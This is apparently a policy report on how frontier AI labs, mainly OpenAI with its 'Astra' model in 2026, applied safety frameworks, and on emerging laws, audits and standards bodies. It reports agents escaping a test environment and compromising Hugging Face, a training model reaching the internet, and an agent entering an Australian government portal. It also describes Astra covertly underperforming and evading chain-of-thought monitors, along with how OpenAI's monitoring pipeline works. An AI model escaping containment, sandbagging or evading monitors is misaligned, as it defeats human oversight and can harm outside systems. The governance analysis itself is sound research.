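The first pause in the summer of 2026 followed a security breach and was unrelated to Astra's rating. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, the hosting service for AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI stopped its models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems until it had checked each type of work. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes both measures.

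The table compares OpenAI's actions that summer with the framework's rules. The last column lists what OpenAI left out when it announced each step.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Rule in the framework | What the announcement left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | Paused some training after the Hugging Face incident | If safeguards seem to be failing, review whether they are sufficient | Who ordered the pause |
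| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical; paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | A model forecast to reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development | Whether the advisory group made the finding; how much work continued |
| 18 August | Said many Astra workloads were still paused and its largest planned training run was on hold | Critical models need adequate safeguards during development | Who decides when work can resume |
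| 28 August | Restarted the large training run | The same rule | Who approved the restart |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | The advisory group reviews both reports, and leadership decides | The reports, the group's recommendation, the name of the person who decided, and any review by the board |

Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI's first warning. A small group of testers got access to its most advanced hacking functions, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more people who defend computer systems.

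The partial pause is the hardest event to match to the framework. At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI halted only the work that fell short of its new requirements. It could argue that it had specified the safeguards on 7 August, when it listed measures such as isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection of the model's weights and monitoring of Astra whenever it acted as an agent. On that reading, work that met those requirements could go ahead. OpenAI could also argue that the rule did not fully apply until 1 September, when it rated the model Critical.

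Arguably, though, a list of measures is not a standard unless it specifies how well each one has to work. The second argument is also weak, because OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, and the framework requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI only expects to become Critical. OpenAI's conduct was probably compatible with the framework's wording, but only because the wording let OpenAI define the standard later.

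*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not done so when it rated Astra.

The rating looks cautious. The Critical threshold refers to unknown flaws in "many" well-protected systems, though a model can also reach it by carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish. In OpenAI's main test, experts gave Astra source code, standard tools and a goal, and supervised it without offering ideas. It broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained control of an operating system within 12 hours.

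OpenAI could have used the test results to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the one that brought more restrictions. It had succeeded against only two targets, which is not obviously "many". Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also got a perfect score on a public test of hacking skill, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because Astra had seen some of the flaws before. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different one and used that.

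The judgement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient is harder to assess, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in reaching it. Some results support the judgement. In tests where people try to trick the model into helping with hacking, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Other programs then screen for requests that get past the model. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model the opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol attacked them in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of failures in tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

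However, Astra has more control than Sol over its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Reading this text is one of the main ways to monitor a model. When OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so, a monitor that read the chain of thought caught almost all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. In the trap test, a monitor that also saw the model's actions caught every attack, even when Astra knew it was being watched, so the weakness depends on the task and the monitor.

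Under the framework, a Critical model's safeguards must withstand any ability the model has to undermine them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before its release, also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think its other protections were enough, but the Safeguards Report should contain those reasons.

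A similar question is whether the advisory group prompted the restrictions on Astra's hacking functions. The framework allows the group to propose a narrower release if a wider one would be too risky. If it did so with Astra, internal review changed an important release, but the product team might have planned limited access from the start. OpenAI's announcements do not show which happened.

### Models that only the lab uses

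Internal deployment is a gap because labs originally designed much of the process around public release. Many protections, such as refusals and account bans, are aimed at customers. But a lab's own staff may use a model for weeks or months before release, with fewer restrictions and with access to valuable systems. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI employees can connect an internal model to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure.

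OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to agents used only inside the company if they are much more capable than earlier ones. At the High level for hacking, it requires safeguards against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal use. At the same level for biological weapons, the safeguards against misuse apply only to external release, so internal use requires only security against theft. The legal framework covers internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

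Even the stricter rules may have applied too late in the process. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did the damage during a test, before ordinary use by staff was in question. At the time, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and the most advanced training runs, and it says it did not cover all training runs and all other uses of models with tools.

The timing of outside tests matters for the same reason. Outside tests just before release can protect the public, but by then the lab has already taken the risk of using the model internally. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked companies about internal deployment and outside testing, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. The institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company "rather than after",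 which suggests that the reviewers thought OpenAI had been assessing them too late. The institute gave Google DeepMind credit for adding internal deployment to its framework.

At least some outside testing of Astra seems to have come after internal work on it began. On 7 August, OpenAI said it was pausing some internal activities involving the model and would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test it. Those activities may have been training and testing rather than everyday use by staff, so the announcement does not show that employees were using Astra as an assistant before any outsider had examined it.

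OpenAI did add its own checks. Astra had to pass tests of its behaviour before any staff could use it, and only some staff could use it at first. Automated monitors checked everything it did with tools and alerted people who could stop the work. OpenAI later built a similar system for customers, so internal use also served as a trial of the safeguards.

By November 2026 the company had extended the principle. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. On paper, this closes much of the gap. The requirement would also have applied to a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI shelved, because the company can still use a model internally after deciding not to sell it. But OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may"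 review these decisions. Outsiders have little way to tell when it does, because they get no system card for a model used only inside the company.

### From policy to engineering

Staff have to turn a framework's general requirement to keep risk low during development into specific instructions for the people who run the computers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff required, for example, that any code a model writes run inside a sealed environment, and that networks be designed so that one breach cannot expose the internet or other internal systems. Engineers then moved each type of work to the new environments, starting with safety research, and anything they had not moved stayed paused.

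Under OpenAI's monitoring rules, small detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which investigate the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This makes pausing the default and gives the power to stop a training run to on-call staff, who can act much faster than a committee of executives.

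The system uses a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident with the new monitors in place. The monitors issued an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. This was an easy test because OpenAI had designed the monitors with that incident in mind.

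On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, ITHome reports. The monitoring worked quickly, but the barrier meant to keep the model off the internet had failed less than a month after OpenAI restarted its large training run.

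This work needs people who understand both the policy and the technical systems, and it matters which team they work in. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If staff with these skills moved into product and research teams, they might find it easier to get safeguards built but harder to report that a model is not ready, because their managers would be waiting to release it.

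### Raising concerns

Staff need a way to report suspected violations of their lab's own rules. At OpenAI, any employee can report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports and to act on those that prove true. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, employees could report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promised that complaints about the officer could go to the board. That exception matters because the officer also approves releases and could be the person who broke the rules. California's law on frontier AI also protects some lab employees who report serious dangers.

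People may not feel safe using a company's whistleblowing policy, so the Future of Life Institute grades companies on their record and culture as well as their written rules. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. They found no clear reporting channel at Z.ai.

Internal channels work best when someone breaks a definite rule, but safety frameworks leave most of the important decisions to judgement. Better protection for employees who report problems would not fix this. An OpenAI employee could report a missing Safeguards Report. But if leadership read the report, disagreed with the advisory group and released the model anyway, it would have followed the framework. An employee who thought the release was reckless could still report it, but could not point to a violation.

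Talking to an independent outsider would help with such cases. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors" inside the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, one of the four, has a list of approved employees. If anyone else contacts them, Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

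OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. A company has to protect its secrets, and an approved list is one way to do it. But an engineer worried about a release may not want the company to know they are talking to an assessor, and under Apollo's terms the company would have to know before the conversation got very far.

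## Binding law, outside audits and an industry standards body

OpenAI allows outside assessments on terms it helps set. People who want public law to govern the frontier labs think a company should not write its own safety rules or choose its own assessors. By late 2026, three American states and the European Union had turned parts of the labs' safety frameworks into legal duties. The White House had settled for a voluntary accord, and three labs were planning their own standards body.

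### Why companies should not police themselves

The people who judge whether a model is safe enough to sell usually work for the company that will sell it, which can affect even honest judgments. In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether "halt further development" meant stopping all work on Astra or allowed much of it to continue. An outside body would have had no financial reason to prefer the second reading.

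Competition makes this worse. Suppose two labs would each like to test a new model for another month, but only if the other waits too. A lab that waits alone loses customers, so both release early. Neither lab can fix this with its own policy, which binds nobody else, but a law can require both to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic both tied some of their commitments to what rivals do, which makes sense for each company but doesn't solve the problem.

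A lab also doesn't bear most of the harm if something goes badly wrong. In an invented example, releasing a model a month early earns a lab an extra $1 billion but adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $300 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $3 billion, three times the gain. But if the lab would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, its own expected loss is only $200 million. On average, the lab gains $800 million and everyone else loses $2.8 billion. The same gap appears whenever a company can cause more damage than it can pay for.

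In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the incident on 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The government had not agreed to take part in any test of OpenAI's agents, and it later called the company's disclosure inadequate.

The heads of the leading labs accept some of this argument. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares what three of them had proposed by July. Amodei wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, a federal agency that could block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, which would start with voluntary reviews and might later control access to the market. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggests a US-led forum, modeled on the International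 Atomic Energy Agency, that certifies countries and companies. All three would limit the rules to the most powerful models, but only Amodei's proposal would give a government the final say from the start.

### What binding rules could cost

Compliance takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If an annual audit costs $5 million, a lab with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the audit, while a lab with $50 million spends 10%. Axios points out that large labs also already employ the lawyers and security teams they would need. Rules meant to restrain large labs could therefore protect them from competition.

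Some people suspect this is the purpose. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He agreed that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was about who writes them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for new regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. He warned that this could look like "moat digging".

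Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes smaller companies' complaint about a federal framework that the government discussed with major AI companies but did not publish. A start-up can hardly prepare for a review if only its larger competitors know what the reviewers want.

Another objection is delay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in August that rules delaying a new model by as little as a month would put America's lead over China at greater risk. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called one proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for a licence. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* takes Zuckerberg's point seriously but notes that no public analysis compares the harm of a month's delay with its benefits. A review also need not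 delay a release by its full length. OpenAI chose to take 27 days between its first warning about Astra and a release, and a regulator could have worked alongside it during that time.

A harder problem for legislators is that rules go out of date. Anthropic has had to keep revising its policy, partly because it could no longer use its tests to answer the questions it had set. A statute that named those tests would have needed the same revisions, on a legislature's schedule. American state legislators have mostly avoided this problem by requiring labs to have a safety framework and letting them decide what goes in it.

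### California, New York and Illinois

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law took effect the following January. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Much of the complaint about small firms therefore doesn't apply to this law.

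These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and the state keeps these summaries out of public records. Employees who raise concerns get legal protection. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of serious harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as in OpenAI's legal framework. The definition doesn't cover discrimination, fraud or job losses, which take up much of the Partnership on AI's guidance.

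Anthropic supported the bill, along with labour and civil society groups, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic already had a published framework, so the law required less new work from it than from a competitor without one. That is consistent with both the charge that Anthropic wanted to use regulation to hold back competitors and the more generous explanation that it wanted others to accept a duty it had already accepted.

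Anthropic faced no consequences when it admitted that it had missed a testing deadline in 2024. Under SB 53, however, a large developer that breaks its published framework may face a civil penalty, and it also breaks the law if it makes materially false statements about its compliance. But developers still set their own deadlines. Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by giving itself more time between tests, and SB 53 would allow that as long as the company published the change and its reasons. The risk of a penalty may also lead a lab with cautious lawyers to promise less.

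New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), large developers must also file disclosures much like a registration, name responsible contacts and help pay for the law's administration. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees these requirements, giving the state a regulator whose staff can specialise.

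Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act made Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
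|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models; report incidents | Similar, plus disclosures and payments to the state | Similar, plus an annual independent audit |
| Time limit for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
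| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who checks compliance | Attorney general | The same office and the attorney general | An independent auditor, as well as the state |

The time limits for Illinois come from *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), a page by the Illinois Senate Republicans.

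The Illinois framework must cover how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, its cybersecurity and internal governance, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks of internal use. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) adds that the act sets rules on what auditors may see, how they report, how long records must be kept and what the developer must publish. The rules on access matter because an auditor who sees only the documents management selects will tend to find that the company complies.

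Even a thorough auditor will mostly check whether a lab followed its own framework. If the framework promises expert red teaming before any release and the lab skips it once, the auditor should catch that. But if the framework promises only "appropriate testing", the auditor will have few clear violations to find, and the law does not require the auditor to strengthen the promise. The audit duty also begins 18 months after the governor signed the act. If Anthropic keeps revising its policy at its 2026 rate, an auditor in 2028 will be examining a version that does not exist yet.

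The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The companies probably have more to fear from bad publicity and from lawsuits by people they have harmed, who could use a proven violation as evidence.

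Three similar state laws may together amount to a national rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they already do, because frontier developers operate their models in those states as well as everywhere else. Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Tam's *United States* lists bipartisan bills that would require independent audits, evaluations before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none of the bills had become law.

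### The European Union and Australia

The EU AI Act gives its regulator much more power. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

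The AI Office, part of the European Commission, checks compliance. It can ask for documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The act describes the duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains one way to meet them. Signing the code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

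A signatory writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office a report on each model. OpenAI's model reports come from this requirement. A signatory should also have independent outside evaluators test each model, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Very few people can test a frontier model properly, so the second exception could be important.

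The Code has the same weakness as the state laws, since each company proposes its own thresholds. The difference is that the AI Office can press a company to change a threshold it thinks is too high, and it has serious penalties in reserve. Whether it uses them against a large American company depends partly on politics. A regulator that cannot match the labs' salaries will also find it hard to win a technical argument with them.

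Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would write its own binding rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan, which would require companies to maintain security controls, publish frameworks, report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluation of their models. A new regulator would enforce these duties with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute, and companies that broke them would face "significant penalties". On the same day, the government published the recommendations of its review into the Medicare incident. The plan does not yet have a start date, thresholds or a draft bill.

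### Who audits the auditors

An audit is not very useful if the auditor is afraid of losing the client. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. The agencies' concern for their reputations did not prevent this, because an issuer that expected a bad rating from one agency could go to another.

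AI labs could do the same with auditors. Under the Illinois law the developer hires the auditor, so being a separate company isn't enough to make the auditor independent. Legislators could forbid auditors to sell other services to the same lab, or make labs change auditors every few years. They could also have a regulator choose the auditor and charge the lab for the work. The last option does the most to keep auditors from losing contracts over harsh reports, but the regulator has to know which auditors are good.

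California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern those who check AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private organisations to verify the safety of AI systems. A developer whose model they had certified would get a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. That would give labs a commercial reason to submit to checks they could otherwise avoid, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. People hurt by a certified model could also find it harder to get compensation.

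Under the version of AB 1405 that the Assembly passed in 2025, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take reports of misconduct. The register would give whistleblowers somewhere to report a bad audit, but it would not make auditors competent.

Few people know this subject well, which creates conflicts of interest. The three labs' planned standards body has reportedly considered Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers. Barnes founded METR, which reviews the labs' risk reports. Christiano advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. If the same few people advise the standards body, run the testing organisations and sit on a lab's board, it becomes difficult to tell whether these groups are independent of each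 other.

### The White House Accord

The US government has so far preferred companies' promises to binding law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four layers of control that companies are asked to establish under the accord.

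Companies should first have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how they behave, both during training and after release. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and prevent models from hacking into other systems. An internal team should oversee the controls, checking whether they work and whether staff fix the problems they find. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then make its own assessment. Finally, an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone else and make sure that the company acts on them.

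This is close to Schuett's three lines of defence, with an external auditor added. If the companies do it properly, it would fill most of the gaps he found at the leading labs.

However, the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". Kumari's *US AI accord* reports that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore hire a different auditor to apply a different standard, and readers will not be able to compare the results. Much of the industry, including Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developers, did not sign.

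The promises became somewhat more definite on 3 December, when members of Trump's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some dates. The broadcaster CNA reported the White House's statement.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

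The order of the deadlines is a little odd. The auditors should be in place a month before the standards they will audit against, and the board committees may meet to review compliance on the day those standards are due. The dates are still useful because on 1 January anyone can ask the six companies to name their auditors, and a company that refuses will have to explain why.

The accord could also acquire some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and Ferguson has opened an investigation into several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. If a signatory claimed to have met the accord's terms when it hadn't, the commission might treat that as deception, much as it does when companies break their own privacy policies. Ferguson is also a vice-chair of a White House task force that is considering how existing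 liability law applies to AI companies. The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

### The planned standards authority

The labs' standards body began with an essay Hassabis published in July 2026. He proposed that the United States create an organisation, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to test the most powerful models before release. He said it would need a lot of money, probably mostly from industry, to hire good people and pay for computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

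FINRA oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it and have representatives on its board, but it answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. A barred broker cannot carry on without FINRA, because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it.

The labs' version, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would have none of this backing at first. The labs had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. By late September they were going ahead alone and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

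The authority would set qualifications for auditors and guidelines for reporting incidents, define how labs should carry out their voluntary commitments, and support outside organisations that test models before release. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* says that the working group disagrees about whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members think CAISI has too few resources to test them thoroughly. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody has yet set out the authority's enforcement powers.

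Common standards would be an improvement, because the labs' frameworks don't all cover the same harms and customers can't easily compare the companies. An authority could require all the labs to report the same tests. It could also refuse to recognise an auditor who had been too lenient with a client, which no single lab has much reason to do.

But the comparison with FINRA is weak on the AI body's main job, which would be to examine new models before release. FINRA has little to do with approving new investment products, as The Next Web points out. And without a law that makes membership compulsory, a lab that dislikes a finding can leave, though labs might stay to protect their reputations or because large customers insist on it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that design choices like these will determine whether a FINRA-style body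 works.

Meta is the most prominent sceptic of the proposed regulator, which Zuckerberg discussed with Trump by telephone in mid-August. A senior White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg opposed it. Another person said that Trump had made the call and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to change his position, but wanted any appointees to share the president's light-touch approach. Meta declined to comment. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks persuaded the White House in May to shelve a milder measure, an executive order on oversight of powerful models. OpenAI supported that order.

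Sacks has proposed a lighter approach, modelled on the Motion Picture Association, which runs the voluntary film rating system. He argues that the film industry's standards forestalled more intrusive government action. That is a fair description of film ratings, but a wrongly rated model does more damage than a wrongly rated film.

李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the authority's first round of assessments is not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models, though they could come under the standards later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the authority will become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers will have little say in its standards. Their worry is reasonable, because a rule that a developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model, for example, would be easy for OpenAI to meet but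 impossible for anyone who publishes weights.

Antitrust law is a further obstacle. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver so that labs can coordinate on safety standards, because competitors who agree to slow their products down could otherwise look like a cartel. A government supervisor would help because it could check that the labs were discussing safety and not prices. The labs have ended up with the version of the plan that most needs a waiver, and Ferguson is less likely to grant one for it than for the other versions.

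### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei's essay of 12 September also proposed that labs give outside evaluators permanent access to verify their safety measures. Anthropic committed to this whether or not its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. In November, OpenAI announced embedded assessors, its first attempt to do so.

An annual audit can miss a model that a lab trains, uses internally for weeks and releases before the next audit. An evaluator with permanent on-site access could see the tests as they happen and ask why a team had dropped one. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report suggests how useful such access could be, since METR could not have done its calculation from the public text.

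Bank supervision offers a precedent for outside audits. American regulators keep examiners at the largest banks all year, and those examiners can demand records because they work for the government. An AI lab's evaluators see only what the lab agrees to show them. According to Von Arx, OpenAI does not show them internal messages, where an engineer is most likely to say that a test went badly.

People who work beside a company's staff for years may also come to see things as the staff do. Bank regulators rotate their examiners to limit this risk. Evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill have another reason to keep quiet, because a critical public report could end their access. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raises the question of who chooses the watchdogs. Under the present pledges, the labs choose them.

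Musk has suggested that competing labs test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill to do this and no reason to go easy on each other, but they also have strong incentives to exaggerate a competitor's faults and learn its secrets. In GovAI's 2023 survey, letting labs scrutinise each other was among the less popular ideas.

### What each checker can see and stop

| Checker | Who pays | What it may see | What it can stop |
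|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York authorities | The public; in New York, developers also contribute | Published frameworks, incident reports and other filings | No power to approve releases; can seek fines |
| Illinois auditor | The developer | Company material, under access rules in the act | Nothing directly |
| EU AI Office | The public | Documents and, if necessary, the model itself | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
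| Auditor under the White House Accord | The company | Whatever the company agrees to show | Nothing; a board committee receives its findings |
| Planned standards authority | Probably mostly industry | Undecided; it may test models | Undecided |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on each agreement | Internal work, within limits the lab accepts | Nothing; they can warn the lab and perhaps the public |

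Of these checkers, only the EU's regulator can order a model off the market, and its staff do not work inside the labs. The embedded evaluators are much closer to the work but would have to persuade the lab to stop. This division is partly sensible, because a lab will speak more freely to someone who cannot fine it and may tell a regulator only what the law requires.

The two could be connected without a new agency. A state could require embedded evaluators and auditors to report serious violations to its attorney general, and forbid labs from ending their access in retaliation. It could also choose the auditors itself and collect their fees from the labs. New York already charges large developers for the cost of supervising them, so it has a way to collect the money.

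## Whether outside recommendations change what companies do

Most outsiders who deal with the labs can only advise them. Companies sometimes do what outsiders recommend, but that alone doesn't show that the recommendation was the reason. If an institute advises labs to hire outside testers and a lab hires some a year later, the institute may have persuaded it, but the lab may already have planned to hire them, or a large customer may have insisted.

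A recommendation counts as having influenced a company if it came before the practice, the company carried the practice out rather than just promising it, and there is some reason to think the company would not have done so anyway. Dates usually show which came first. The other two conditions take more evidence to establish, and there is very little evidence about what companies would have done without the advice.

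### Outside testing before release

Advisers have wanted third-party testing of models for years, and some labs now do it. Brundage and colleagues recommended outside audits and red team exercises in 2020. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early access to outside experts, including the group that later became METR. The White House asked for outside testing that July, and seven companies signed eight voluntary commitments, including one to test models internally and externally for dangers such as help with weapons and cyberattacks. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

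Companies next agreed to government testing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that by the end of 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, examine their models directly. In 2026 the British institute and the security company Irregular tested Astra before its release. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that President Trump has chosen a voluntary partnership in which developers let US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release.

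The recommendation came first and outside testing does happen, but OpenAI may not have needed the advice. Its staff helped lead the 2020 report, so part of the advice came from inside the company, which had already worked with outside researchers on GPT-2. Labs also have their own reasons to pay for outside tests. They would rather hear about a flaw from a tester than from a customer, and a clean result helps them defend a release. The White House commitments did not start the practice, because GPT-4 came out four months before the first companies signed them.

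The case for outside influence is stronger for government testing. A lab can hire a security company at any time, but a government institute can't test its models until a government sets up the institute and asks for access. The public promise was not enough by itself, since all 16 companies made the same commitments but Wang and colleagues found agreements for government testing at only two. Some of the others, such as Salesforce, don't develop frontier models, but Google and Meta do. Outsiders probably had more effect on who tests the models, and what the testers see, than on whether OpenAI used outside testers at all.

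### Who graded the companies, and how

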